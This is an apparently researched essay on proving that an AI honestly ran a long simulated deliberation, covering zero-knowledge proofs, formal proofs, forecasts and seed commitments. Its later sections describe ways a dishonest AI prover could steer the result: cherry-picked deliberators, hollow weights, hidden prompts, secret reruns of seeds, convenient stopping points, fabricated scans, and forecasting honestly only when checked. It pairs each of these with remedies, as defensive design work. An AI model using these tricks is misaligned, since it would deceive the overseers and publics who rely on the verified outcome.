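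A succinct proof costs far less if it covers only the disputed part of the run. VeriLLM already works this way, using zero-knowledge proofs only when they are needed to settle a disagreement. For the ten emulated people, 20 rounds of halving would narrow the dispute to about eight simulated hours. At Sable's price per operation, the honest government could prove that stretch for about $75,000 instead of $80 billion, and anyone could check the proof without going through the other 68 rounds.

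## Predicting the outcome without running the procedure

If an AI could work out the conclusion of a thousand-year simulation by reasoning, nobody would need to run the simulation or prove that it ran correctly. Several proposals rely on this. In Christiano's 2012 proposal, the AI's goal refers to the number that a person with an unlimited computer would eventually submit, and the AI is supposed to reason about that number. In an online discussion that year, one commenter objected that such a scheme made sense only for someone who already had enormous computing power. Another replied that an AI told to follow whatever program X would output could start on weak hardware, because it would only have to reason about X's likely outputs rather than run X.

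The reply was that the AI might not have to run X in principle but might have to in practice. If the AI could learn the exact output only by completing the computation, it might "eat the universe" for the resources to do so. Another participant was less worried, reasoning that an AI able to see that taking over the world would serve its goal could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. This argument depends on the AI being able to make at least rough predictions about a computation it cannot run.

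Christiano's essay on Arbital suggests that, for an AI, estimating how a process of reflection would rate an action seems no more or less complicated than estimating the value of the action's consequences. But the laptop's owner can't get a proof of such a prediction in the usual way, because the standard prover needs the whole trace, and an AI that has only predicted y does not have it. If the AI somehow learned that four steps of the toy program lead from 3 to 96, it would still lack the intermediate values 10, 4 and 17 that the prover needs.

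### No shortcut for every program

The *time hierarchy theorem*, which Hartmanis and Stearns first proved in 1965, shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. For any reasonable time limit f(n), where n is the length of the input, there is a yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve in time proportional to f(n) · log f(n), but no computer can solve in time that grows more slowly than f(n).

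The proof works by defeating a predictor. Suppose a company sells a program K that predicts, within 10^10 steps, whether any given program will answer "yes" within 10^20 steps. A customer can defeat K as follows:

1. Write a program N that takes another program's code as its input.
2. Have N ask K how that program would respond to its own code, and then give the opposite answer.
3. Run N on N's own code. If K predicts "yes", N answers "no", and if K predicts "no", N answers "yes".

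N takes barely more than 10^10 steps, so K should predict it correctly, but K is wrong whichever answer it gives. So no predictor can be both always right and always much faster than the program it predicts. Hugh used the same trick when he contradicted the machine in HCH.

The theorem does not apply to a single P and x. For those, a program that simply prints y is as fast as possible, and the difficulty is knowing which y to print. Sometimes that is easy. The toy program, which replaces s with s² + 1 modulo 97, continues like this:

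> 3, 10, 4, 17, 96, 2, 5, 26, 95, 5

The number 5 has appeared again, so 5, 26 and 95 will repeat forever. Since 10^30 − 6 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, the number after 10^30 steps is 26. Nine steps of arithmetic are enough to find the outcome of a run that would take an ordinary processor far longer than the age of the universe.

This works because the toy program has only 97 possible states. Ten simulated people with petabytes of memory could return to an earlier state only by forgetting everything that had happened since.

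### Formal proofs as certificates

The argument about the repeating numbers is a short proof that P(x) = y, and someone could write it in Lean for a computer to check. Such a proof may be hard to find even if it is easy to check. The time hierarchy theorem doesn't rule out easily checked proofs, because it limits how fast a computer can find an answer, not how fast it can check a proof of one.

Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case. It states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2. Equivalently, a program that tries every combination of a, b, c and n in turn and stops at the first solution will never stop. A finite proof can establish this, but running the program cannot, because the run would never end.

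In August 2026, Claude wrote the first complete machine-checked proof. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents worked for 11 days and produced about six billion tokens, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. According to Anthropic's walk-through, the proof contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of Lean.

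Checking all this is mechanical. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a human effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, found that the proof takes nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the fastest checker checks all of Mathlib in 63 seconds. If the same ratio holds for checking, it would take about 20 minutes to check the proof.

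The checker has to be correct too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 accept a very short, bogus proof of the theorem. To look for this kind of cheating in Claude's proof, Buzzard had asked an agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and it flagged roughly 100. Independent checkers are another safeguard, since one may reject a bogus proof that another accepts. Lean Kernel Arena tests many of them on valid and invalid proofs, and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept.

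Formal arguments can also succeed where simulation would never finish. In Christiano's proposal, the person may simulate a world containing the AI, which may itself be trying to simulate the person, and so on without end. *acausal normalcy*, an essay on the EA Forum, considers two agents trying to reach an agreement by reasoning about each other. It observes that formal proofs about each other would take them much less computation than simulations and would avoid the endless nesting.

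### Why a simulated society is harder than Fermat

Fermat's Last Theorem covers infinitely many cases, but its proof deals with them together, using general theorems about elliptic curves and related objects. A proof about the ten simulated people would also need general theorems, such as one showing that any person with a certain kind of brain who hears a certain argument will accept it, whatever they have heard before. Nobody has such theorems, and their premises would have to include petabytes of synapse strengths. The same problem arises on a smaller scale for a panel of language models. The only known rule connecting the 32 billion weights of Qwen2.5-32B with its verdict on a moral dilemma is the arithmetic of running the model.

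If a run ends, its outcome can always be proved formally by listing every state and showing that each follows from the one before. But this proof is just the trace written in Lean, so it saves no work compared with running the procedure.

The outcome might still be easy to guess, perhaps because the arguments for y are so good that almost any conversation among the ten would end in it. A proof would have to show that the actual conversation was not an exception, which is hard to do without following it.

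Designers can build structure into P that makes some runs unnecessary. For example, if 1,000 panels vote and the majority decides, the outcome is certain once 501 panels have voted the same way. The AI can prove those 501 runs and add a one-line argument that the other 499 cannot change the result. This saves at most about half of the work.

Avoiding more of the computation would require a theory of how people's values develop. *extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Christiano and others leave all the hard work to simulated people. It proposes instead to identify the human decision procedure, idealize it by its own criteria, and derive a utility function from the result. Ku's MetaEthical.AI follows roughly this plan. If the theory were simple enough, mathematicians could prove things about its output much as they do about elliptic curves. But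 nobody has such a theory, which is why Christiano and others rely on simulated people.

### Proving less about the output

People might need only a proof that y lies in a permitted set, not its exact value. Such a proof can be very short. The cut-down version of Christiano's proposal outputs the first number that the person-model submits. Suppose its designers add one line that replaces any number below 0 or above 100 with "undecided". That line and the program's step limits are enough to prove, without running the program, that the output is a number from 0 to 100 or "undecided", whatever the person-model does in its million turns.

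The toy program already has a property of this kind. Every step produces one more than a square, and only 49 of the 97 numbers have that form. This excludes an output of 6 after any number of steps. It doesn't exclude 50, the false output that the dishonest provers reported earlier, because 50 is 7² + 1.

A property is easy to prove when the program's text guarantees it regardless of what the participants conclude. For example, the last line of P may be enough to prove that the output is either yes or no. Proving that the output is yes means answering the original question, which may require running the whole procedure.

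For a decision about humanity's future, the permitted set could contain only options that people could tolerate even if the deliberation went badly. This would limit the damage from a false report as well as from a flaw in P. But the designers would have to choose the options using their present moral judgment, which the deliberation was supposed to improve on. If the designers found the best option repugnant, the ten people could not choose it.

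### A short proof that someone checked a long one

Suppose the AI finds a formal proof that P(x) = y, but the proof is a billion lines long. It can run a Lean checker on the proof and give the laptop a succinct argument that the checker accepted it. This is again a proof of execution, but for the checker instead of P. The length of the trace now depends on the length of the formal proof, which may be far shorter than the run of P.

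Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, tested this idea on small theorems. Their macroLean system runs an existing Lean checker inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine. For a theorem S, it proves this statement:

> There is a formal proof p that the checker accepts as a proof of S.

For the theorem that n + m = m + n, they measured the following:

| Method | Time to produce the argument | Time to check | Size |
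|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the Lean proof directly | None | 2.6 ms | 61 KB |
| macroLean without zero knowledge | 120 s | 135 ms | 5.6 MB |
| macroLean with zero knowledge | 957 s | 276 ms | 4 KB |

The laptop would do better to check a proof this small directly. But the zero-knowledge version stayed at about 4 kilobytes and took about 0.3 seconds to check for all three theorems tested, so it could save time on proofs that take much longer than that to check. Producing the argument, even without zero knowledge, took about 46,000 times as long as checking the Lean proof directly. At that ratio, certifying a proof that takes 20 minutes to check would take nearly two years on one machine, although many machines could share the work.

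A bug in the checker would undermine the argument too. Wang and colleagues report that Google used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, without revealing the algorithm. Trail of Bits found bugs in the code that defined the claim, and used them to make a valid proof of the false claim that it had an even faster one. An AI that knew of a bug in Lean could similarly make a valid proof for any y. Zero knowledge would then hide the bogus formal proof from anyone who might have noticed something odd about it, so the AI should have to publish the formal proof as well.

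### Forecasts

An AI that has neither a trace nor a formal proof can still offer a forecast, such as a 93% chance that P will output "yes" on input x. No proof system can certify this forecast as it stands. Soundness limits the chance that a verifier will accept a false statement, but the 93% describes only the AI's uncertainty, since P and x already determine the output. Another honest AI with different information could forecast 40% without either AI making a false statement about P.

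Critics of indirect normativity have also argued that if nobody can predict a very long deliberation exactly, someone has to say what makes an approximate prediction valid, which may be as hard as specifying the goal in some other way. Christiano proposes defining the goal as the exact output and letting the AI act on its uncertainty about that output, as it would with any other unknown fact. This is reasonable for an AI that is choosing its own actions and is trying to estimate the output accurately. But the laptop's owner sees only a number and cannot tell whether it is a sincere estimate or was made up.

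A proof becomes possible once P's designers define "valid approximation" formally. They have several options.

The simplest definition specifies a forecasting program, F. F might prompt an open-weight model 1,000 times to predict P's output, then report the share of "yes" answers. A prover can run F and prove the result with little computation. But people then defer to F, and the reasons for deferring to ten people who have reflected for a thousand years apply to F only if it predicts their conclusions well.

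**A track record** would help to show whether it does. F could forecast the results of 200 deliberations that are each short enough to run, and lose (p − o)² points on each, where p is the probability it gave to "yes" and o is 1 if the answer was "yes" and 0 if it was "no". A forecast of 93% loses 0.0049 points when the answer is "yes" and 0.8649 when it is "no". The prover can prove that the 200 runs and the total score were computed correctly. This would be good evidence about short deliberations, but skill at predicting a day of discussion may not extend to a thousand years of it. A deceptive AI could also forecast honestly whenever someone could check, and lie about the one deliberation that nobody could run. Fixing F in advance makes this harder, but F may still be able to recognize the important question.

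If P uses random numbers, the 93% could instead mean a **share of runs**: P outputs "yes" for 93% of all possible random inputs. This claim is either true or false, but testing it requires running P many times. With 1,000 runs, the standard error would be just under one percentage point, and the test would take 1,000 times the computation that prediction was supposed to avoid.

### A person defined by a hash

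Christiano argued that the AI's forecasts would be good enough to prevent the worst mistakes. People cannot compute the output of the 2012 definition either, but they can be fairly sure that it would condemn torturing humans. If the AI can carry out any reasoning that people can, it will also conclude that it should avoid torture.

A commenter in the 2012 discussion tested this argument by changing one detail of the definition. The altered version contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain-scan data. It first searches all possible data files by brute force until it finds the one with the right hash, and then continues as before.

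Both versions pick out the same person and have the same output, provided that only one file matches. For that, the hash must be longer than the data. With the usual 256-bit digest, so many files would match that the search would probably stop at a wrong one. Suppose that the data fit into 1,000 bits, far fewer than a brain would need, and that the hash has 1,100 bits. The chance that any other 1,000-bit file matches is then at most about

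> 2^1000 × 2^−1100 = 2^−100.

The search must check up to 10^301 files, which could take more than 10^272 years at 10^21 files per second. The altered definition is as exact as the original, but an AI that cannot break the hash function has no feasible way to infer the output from it.

People can still be fairly sure that the output would condemn torture, because they know that the hash came from a human brain. The definition doesn't contain that fact, so an AI that has only the definition sees 1,100 random-looking bits that could stand for anything. An exact definition therefore does not guarantee that the AI can reason about the output as well as the people who wrote the definition.

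Christiano had partly anticipated this, suggesting that an AI that cannot do the reasoning itself could recognize that humans are good at predicting other humans, and could borrow their models or ask them. The commenter replied that the AI would first need a usable model of a human, and that it was unclear what the AI could ask when nobody knew how to formalize "torture". The commenter had no strong argument that an AI would fail with the original, unhashed data, but thought success implausible with the computing power it might have at the start.

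Christiano's reply has become much stronger since 2012. Language models learn a great deal about people from text and can discuss torture without a formal definition of it. Given a note that the hash came from a volunteer's brain scan, such a model would predict at once that the volunteer opposes torture. But this prediction would rest on the note and on general information about people, and would be much the same for almost any volunteer. Such information can help an AI avoid acts that nearly everyone condemns, but it is much less useful for predicting what ten particular people would conclude after a thousand years about a question that divides people today.

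## What a valid proof leaves to the prover's choice

The statement "P on input x outputs y within T steps" concerns one program and one input. If the AI chose either, it may in effect have chosen y too, and the proof will still be valid. The input specifies the ten people, the scans or model weights that represent them, everything they can read, and the seed for P's random numbers. The AI may also control when the discussion ends and which of several finished runs the public sees.

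### Choosing the deliberators

Suppose 30% of the volunteers on a large public register already lean toward y. If the AI picks ten of them, it can ensure that at least six lean toward y, whereas the chance of that is 4.7% if the organizers draw the ten at random.

The AI may not even need a majority, because some participants hardly ever change their verdicts. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's experiment, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in six of 1,000 debates with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Gemini changed its own in 41.2%. Before any discussion, GPT-4.1 had cleared the person telling the story in about four cases out of five, and Gemini in about half. Someone who wanted lenient verdicts could therefore get more of them by including GPT-4.1 in the deliberation.

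The prover also has choices about the data behind each simulated person. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) studied language models used in place of survey respondents. Cummins combined nine models, a few settings for randomness or reasoning effort, three amounts of personal information and three ways of presenting the questions to make 252 versions of one small study. Versions that reproduced one feature of the human answers well often did badly on another. Cummins also reran part of a published study in 66 ways, and the correlation between the simulated and human patterns of answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. All of these choices were defensible, so an AI could pick the version whose simulated people favored y and still defend its choice.

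### Hollow model weights

A public statement may identify the participants' model only by a commitment, which fixes a file without revealing it, so people may know little about the model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how to fill a large declared architecture with weights that give the same output as a much smaller model, because the extra parameters do not affect the output. A company can run the small model and later prove, correctly, that the large one gives the same output. In the paper's test, a 6-layer model passed for one with 12 layers and twice the width. A genuine model of the larger size took 2.4 times as long as the 6-layer model to process a prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate text.

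The proof system works correctly here, since the output does follow from the committed weights. But people might believe that ten large, capable models had discussed their future when ten small ones had. Keeping the weights secret would also hide whether someone had trained them to favor y. Gong and colleagues discuss only partial defenses, such as proving that the weights are not all zero, but other hollow weights might pass that test. Their attack does not apply to weights that are public or tied to a published reference, which is a strong reason to use open weights for a deliberation.

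Open weights can still carry a bias from training. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose that a developer commit to the architecture, training data and initial weights before training, then answer an auditor's random challenges about individual training steps. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years and that the method would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B. A similar method could link a person-model to the recordings used to train it.

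### What the participants read

P might give the ten people a library, a briefing and some instructions. Leaving out three books could change the result, and so could one sentence in the briefing. Solberg warns that a server may put its own text in front of a user's prompt. The verifier must therefore receive the whole sequence that the proof covers, including any such text.

Companies often want to keep these instructions secret, so Song's FlashProve-Next lets them commit to hidden prompts. In a deliberation, the hidden prompt could be "Favor y whenever the arguments are close", and a valid proof would show only that the model had received it. Every instruction therefore has to be public, though the brain scans can stay private.

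### Stopping at a convenient moment

If the ten vote once a year, and a majority favors y in 50 of the thousand years, an AI that can choose when to stop can report the result from one of those 50. Recursion makes this easy because it gives the AI a complete, valid proof at the end of every simulated year. The statement "after 412 years, the majority favored y" may be true even if the majority no longer favored y in year 413.

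Stopping a deliberation early can also preserve the effects of arbitrary procedural choices, such as speaking order, that would otherwise fade. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for a simulated Republican, a Democrat and a neutral participant. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, all three leaned further right in the early rounds if the Republican spoke first, and further left if the Democrat did. The difference had mostly disappeared by the concluding remarks. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), however, found that reversing the order had no significant effect on the models' confidence or on how often they agreed.

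The remedy is to write the stopping rule into P, such as "stop after 1,000 years", or "stop once eight of the ten have agreed for 50 years in a row, and after 1,000 years at the latest". An AI that stops at any other time then has no valid proof, because it did not run P as written.

### Sixty secret runs

The random seed may determine who speaks first, which book someone opens, or which word a model chooses. Suppose P reaches y for 5% of all seeds. If the AI secretly runs P with 60 different seeds, the chance that it gets y at least once is

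> 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

The prover can run the deliberation many times, publish one run that reached conclusion y with a valid proof, and delete the rest. Every step of the published run is genuine, and nothing in it shows that other runs took place. If each run has a small probability p of reaching y, the prover needs about 3/p runs for a 95% chance that at least one does, or 3,000 runs if p is one in a thousand.

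Secret runs add little to the AI's total computation, because it has to prove only one of them. With a prover overhead of 50, an honest run and its proof take 51 times as much computation as a run alone. Sixty runs and one proof take 110 times as much, or about twice the honest total. For the panel of language models that produces 21 statements, sixty runs at the speeds Solberg measured would take less than an hour on one rented graphics card and cost about $2.

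If P takes fresh random numbers every year, the AI can save even more computation. It can run the first 900 years once and then try 60 different versions of the last century, for a total of 6.9C.

### Committing first and drawing the seed afterward

The remedy is to fix everything else before anyone knows the seed:

1. The organizers publish P, including its stopping rule, and a digest of every input except the seed. They enter these in a public register.
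2. They name a future event that will produce a random value, such as a particular public draw 30 days later.
3. After the draw, everyone computes the seed by hashing the registered entry together with the random value.
4. The AI runs P with that seed and publishes y and the proof by a set deadline.

Sixty trials with other seeds no longer help, because the public will accept only one seed. If its hardware fails, the AI can start again with the same seed. Because P and x determine y, an honest second attempt gives the same result, so the organizers never have a good reason to grant a new seed. If the AI publishes nothing by the deadline, people will at least know that a result is missing.

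The register must accept only one entry for each question. Otherwise the AI could enter 60 slightly different procedures under 60 names, wait for the draw, and report only the one that reached y.

A fair draw reduces the chance of y from 95% to 5%. The organizers could instead register 1,000 runs in advance, derive all their seeds from the same draw and publish the full count. People would then see that only about 50 runs had reached y. This would be easy with a panel of language models, but simulating ten brains a thousand times would take far too much computation.

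### A seed that nobody controls

A *randomness beacon* is a public service that regularly publishes random values that nobody should be able to predict or manipulate. *RANDGENER* (2023) adds that anyone should be able to verify each value from public information. The League of Entropy, whose members include Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL and the Ethereum Foundation, runs such a beacon using a system called drand. Each participating computer holds a share of a secret key, and more than half of the computers must contribute to each new value.

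According to drand's *Security Model*, an attacker who controls enough of these computers can calculate all future values but cannot change any of them. The AI could still rig the draw this way, because it would know the random value before registering P and could make small edits to the library until the resulting seed led to y. drand also relies on pairing-based cryptography, which the NSA's December advisory covers. An AI that had broken this cryptography might be able to predict the beacon without controlling any of the computers.

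As with live challenges to a prover, the organizers can reduce this risk by adding secret numbers that twelve rival governments commit to in advance and reveal after the registration closes. But without a beacon, the last government to reveal could calculate the seed, run P, and withhold its number if it disliked the result. If the others went ahead without it, it would have chosen between two seeds, and its chance of getting a conclusion it wanted would rise from 5% to nearly 10%. Four allied governments that revealed last could choose among 16 seeds, which would raise the chance to 56%.

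They could exploit this only if they could run P before the deadline for revealing. Nobody could finish a thousand-year simulation in an hour, but a small panel might take minutes. The beacon helps if its value comes out after the governments have revealed theirs, because the last government then cannot calculate the seed in time. Another safeguard is a *delay function*, a calculation that takes a long time even on many computers, so that nobody can learn the seed until the deadline has passed. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) proposes that several verifiers jointly generate numbers whose randomness they can certify, which would avoid having to trust the beacon's operator.

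### Trials before the commitment

The AI can also experiment before it registers anything. It might write 200 versions of P, try each with 20 seeds, and register one that reached y in 18 of 20 trials. That version would probably reach y again even though the seed for the actual run is drawn fairly.

Cryptographers have studied a similar problem with elliptic curves. Several standards recommended "verifiably random" curves, whose coefficients are hashes of a published seed, to reassure users that nobody had chosen a secretly weak curve. Users can check that the coefficients match the seed, but not that the seed was random. To demonstrate this, the BADA55 Research Team used 41 graphics cards for about two days to generate some 250 curves, and published three. All three met the standard security criteria, and each had a coefficient that began with the characters BADA55EC, which happens by chance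 about once in four billion curves. Someone with a secret attack on one curve in a trillion could search for a vulnerable one in the same way. The summary of *How to manipulate curve standards* reports that manipulation works even under the most restrictive generation procedures in existing standards.

No proof can show that the AI ran no trials, because calculations on a private computer need not leave a public trace. The designers can make trials less useful by letting the seed choose the ten people from the register. The AI then cannot run trials with the actual group, although it can still look for a version of P that produces y with most groups. Rival organizations could also write their own procedures, and the AI could run them all and publish every result. That would make it harder for any one author to steer the outcome, but somebody would still have to decide which organizations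 may take part.

A large trial simulation, such as one with ten emulated brains, would be expensive and hard to hide. But the AI could learn a good deal from shorter trials with simpler models of the same people.

### Whether the scans are genuine

A commitment fixes the data without showing that they are genuine. The AI could invent ten brains, publish their digests and give valid proofs of everything it computed from them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues face the same problem with training records, because without independent observation a developer could fabricate commitments that are consistent with each other but describe calculations that never happened. Their strongest safeguard is a device, owned by the auditor, that records the traffic between the developer's computers.

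For brain scans, the witness could be the scanner. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in Apple Reference Image, a system for authenticating photographs. The camera's sensor generates a pair of keys during manufacture, and Apple certifies the public one. The sensor signs each raw image with the private key, which Apple says never leaves the sensor. A brain scanner could sign its measurements in the same way, and the AI could prove that x came from signed scans without publishing them.

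People would then have to trust the scanner's manufacturer. *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (2026) makes this point about hardware signatures generally, and adds that they tie a key to a device, not to a person, so a valid signature would not show who was in the scanner. *ZK-IMG* (2022) proves edits to signed photographs, but someone can still stage a misleading scene in front of a working camera. Similarly, the AI could spend a year persuading a volunteer of y before an accurate scan. Witnesses who know the volunteers would have to confirm the volunteers' identities and describe how they had prepared.

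Signatures can also become untrustworthy after they are made. Nikon released photo-signing software for its Z6 III camera on August 27, 2025. The photographer Adam Horshack found a security flaw, and PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes the company confirming a problem on September 4. Nikon then invalidated every certificate it had issued for the feature, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. If someone found such a flaw in a scanner after the deliberation, the proof would remain valid, but nobody could be sure that it concerned real people. Scanning each volunteer on machines from two unrelated manufacturers would reduce the risk.

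Someone also has to turn the raw scans into person-models, and the computer that does this must read the scans. Secure hardware can certify which program ran, but not what data the program kept. Husain and Nguyen built two programs that returned identical photographs and passed the same checks in a simplified copy of Apple's system, but one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data, from which they reconstructed its small 64 × 64 input image almost perfectly. They do not suggest that Apple does this. But volunteers who rely on such a certificate should insist that independent experts read the program and confirm that it cannot store or send anything beyond its intended output.

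### What the public statement must contain

A proof of deliberation means little unless the public statement fixes all of the following. The laptop's owner should get these details from the register, not from the AI.

| Required item | What cryptography can enforce | What institutions or witnesses must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Full code of P, including instructions, speaking order and voting rule | The run followed this code | Who wrote it, and what trials they ran first |
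| Register of volunteers and the rule for drawing ten | The seed selected these ten | The volunteers exist, and nobody packed the register |
| Digests of the scans or recordings, with signatures | The data have not changed since signing | The devices were sound, and each recorded the right person |
| Program that turns scans into person-models | The conversion followed this program | Nobody kept a copy of the scans |
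| Public model weights, or a published reference for them | The run used these weights | How the developer trained the model |
| Everything the participants can read | Nothing was added or left out | The selection is fair and the contents are accurate |
| Formula for the seed and the future draw it uses | The seed follows from the draw | Nobody could predict or control the draw |
| Stopping rule, including an output for "no conclusion" | The run ended when the rule required | The rule was not tuned in earlier trials |
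| Number of runs and the rule for combining them | The result includes every registered run | The organizers have enough computing power for all of them |
| Registration date and deadline for the result | The entry has not changed since registration | There was only one entry, and it came before the draw |

People also have to carry out the checks. The 2005 Brainpool standard included data meant to let anyone verify how its elliptic curves were generated. The BADA55 Research Team later discovered that none of the standard's curves below 512 bits came from the procedure it described, and apparently nobody had tried to verify them. A deliberation's organizers could pay several rival groups to check every entry in the register before the draw.

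## Whether the formal procedure captures the deliberation that was meant

Suppose rival groups have checked every entry in the register, the draw was fair, and the AI has run P exactly as written. The ten simulated people have concluded y, and the proof is valid. P may still fail to capture what was meant, in three ways. The simulated people may not think as the volunteers would have. Even if the models are perfect, a thousand years in a simulation may be a bad way to reflect. And even if the volunteers reflected well, it is not obvious that anyone has to follow their conclusion.

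### From a person to a model

How faithful a person-model must be depends on whether a long discussion corrects small errors or magnifies them. The toy program, which replaces s with s² + 1 modulo 97, does both. Starting values of 3 and 94 both lead to 10 after one step, so the runs are identical from then on. But the neighboring starting values 35, 36 and 37 end differently: 35 moves to 62 and stays there, 36 stays at 36, and 37 eventually cycles through 5, 26 and 95. A prover could give an equally valid proof for each of these three runs.

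Suppose we rate a person's attitude, such as how much they think an animal's pain counts compared with a human's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model's error is 0.001.

| How the error behaves | Error after 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| A new error each year, in a random direction | About 0.03 |
| A new error each year, always in the same direction | 1, the whole scale |
| The same, but discussion removes a tenth of the accumulated error each year | About 0.01 |
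| One error at the start, which grows by 1% a year | Off the scale after about 700 years |

Nobody knows which row describes moral discussion among people. Participants correct one another's slips, which favors the third row. But if all ten models were built with the same method, they may share an error, and the others' agreement would then make each model more confident in it.

It would be enough for the models to have about the same chance of reaching each conclusion as the volunteers. The models don't have to reproduce one particular conversation, since a volunteer who lived the thousand years twice would presumably not say the same things both times. But nobody can measure the volunteers' chances after a thousand years of deliberation, because people live only about 80 years.

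Testers can compare a model with its volunteer over a single day. If they find no fault in 300 such days, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of days are faulty. But the deliberation contains 3.65 million person-days, so they would need to test about 11 million days without finding a fault to be equally confident that it would contain less than one faulty day on average.

Christiano was less worried about the fragility of minds. He argued that if a slightly wrong simulation soon makes bad predictions, a few observations are enough to rule it out, so fragility makes the right model easier to identify. This is a good argument about errors that show up in the recordings, but the recordings come from ordinary life, and none of them shows a person who has been deliberating for centuries. There is still some reason to trust an emulation in that situation, because it copies the mechanism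 that produces the behavior. There is much less reason to trust a language model that has learned to imitate the volunteer.

Some proposals need more than accurate prediction. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong essay, describes a person who wants to drink from a glass of bleach because they believe it holds water. A perfect model would predict that the person drinks it. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky suggests separating what the person ultimately wants from what they believe, replacing their beliefs with the AI's more accurate ones, and running the decision again, so that the person gets water.

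Behavior alone does not show where to make this cut. Researchers studying how to infer goals from actions have proved that favoring simple explanations doesn't settle it either. The simplest explanations include absurd ones, such as that people always do exactly what they want, and the explanations that humans find reasonable are more complex. This is a serious problem for Ku's MetaEthical.AI, which has to find beliefs and preferences inside a brain. The ten simulated people avoid most of it because they can look up what is in the glass and change their own minds.

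### When the simplest explanation is not the person

Christiano published a definition that picks out a person as the simplest model of some recordings. Four months earlier, he had described how such definitions go wrong. If the universe follows short deterministic laws, the simplest model could be those laws plus directions for finding the person. That model would reproduce the recordings perfectly, but it would not isolate anything that P could extract and put into a new conversation.

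A worse hazard is that someone with far greater resources could simulate the person and predict what they will say. If the simulator can also change the person's surroundings, it can control the result of the experiment without the person noticing. The person might also follow timeless decision theory, which means choosing as if they were determining the output of every computation that mirrors their own. Such a person might realize that others are trying to model them and act to influence what the modelers find. Christiano thought that a different measure of complexity might solve any one of these problems, but saw no ready solution to all of them.

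Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops the hazard into a general argument. The Solomonoff prior weighs every program that could have produced some data, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with a few simple rules, already produces very rich behavior.
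2. Some of these universes contain intelligent beings with goals of their own.
3. The beings realize that people elsewhere use simplicity to make important predictions. They arrange for some easily described part of their universe to reproduce the data those people have.
4. Once the people rely on the prediction, the beings change it to suit themselves.

Suppose the intended program needs 1,000 bits, many of them to specify where in our universe the volunteer's recordings are. The beings can work out by reasoning which recordings matter, and this reasoning does not lengthen the program that contains them. If their program has 980 bits, it gets 2^20, or about a million, times the weight of the intended one. A definition that takes the single shortest program would select theirs. Both programs match the recordings perfectly and differ only in what they output afterward.

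The argument that the universal prior is malign is speculative, and people who have thought about it closely disagree. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program can't, strictly speaking, use it or simulate anyone who does, and it is unclear what it would mean for them to look for universes where it is used. Others accept that such programs exist but deny that they hold most of the prior's weight. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a former skeptic says they used to think there was no attack at all, because if good reasoning implies that we may be in somebody's simulation, we should take that seriously. The skeptic has since moved some way toward Christiano's view.

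This disagreement doesn't affect a procedure whose execution can be proved, because such a procedure contains a fixed model of a person instead of a search through all programs. But training that model is also a search, for a neural network that fits the recordings of the volunteer, and many different networks fit them. One of these could match the volunteer on every recording and differ only when a particular question comes up in year 400 of the deliberation, so comparing the model with the recordings would not reveal the difference.

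### A thousand years in a box

In the 2012 discussion of Christiano's proposal, one participant compared it to a kidnapping. Someone locked in a box for life to answer an obvious question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer, may become resentful, fall mentally ill after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. A simulated person would feel the same. The designers can't just remove the parts of the brain that cause boredom and resentment. Entertainment might distract the person or change their values, and someone who knows the simulation stops once they answer may think mainly about dying.

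Christiano replied that the person would have unlimited computing power and would use it first to make life pleasant and find company. Some critics thought this freedom was itself dangerous. The person might innocently create an attractive companion to relieve the loneliness, and end up putting off the question forever. Having to build a world might change someone's character as much as an untested psychedelic drug. The person would also have to create a society of colleagues and keep it productive without letting anyone's values drift, including their own, and one critic considered this far too hard for one individual. Since early decisions affect later ones, the outcome might depend chaotically on what the person happened to do in the first week.

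Unlimited computing power also lets the participants find things they would be better off not finding. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes a search through all possible futures for one that meets a list of criteria. Some horrible futures meet every criterion and look so attractive that they draw in anyone who inspects them. Christiano's proposal inspired the idea. The participants might also simulate the AI that is waiting for their answer, and it might talk them into an answer it can easily satisfy. One reply in the 2012 discussion was that the participants should not simulate that AI, or any other dangerous AI, until they know how to handle it.

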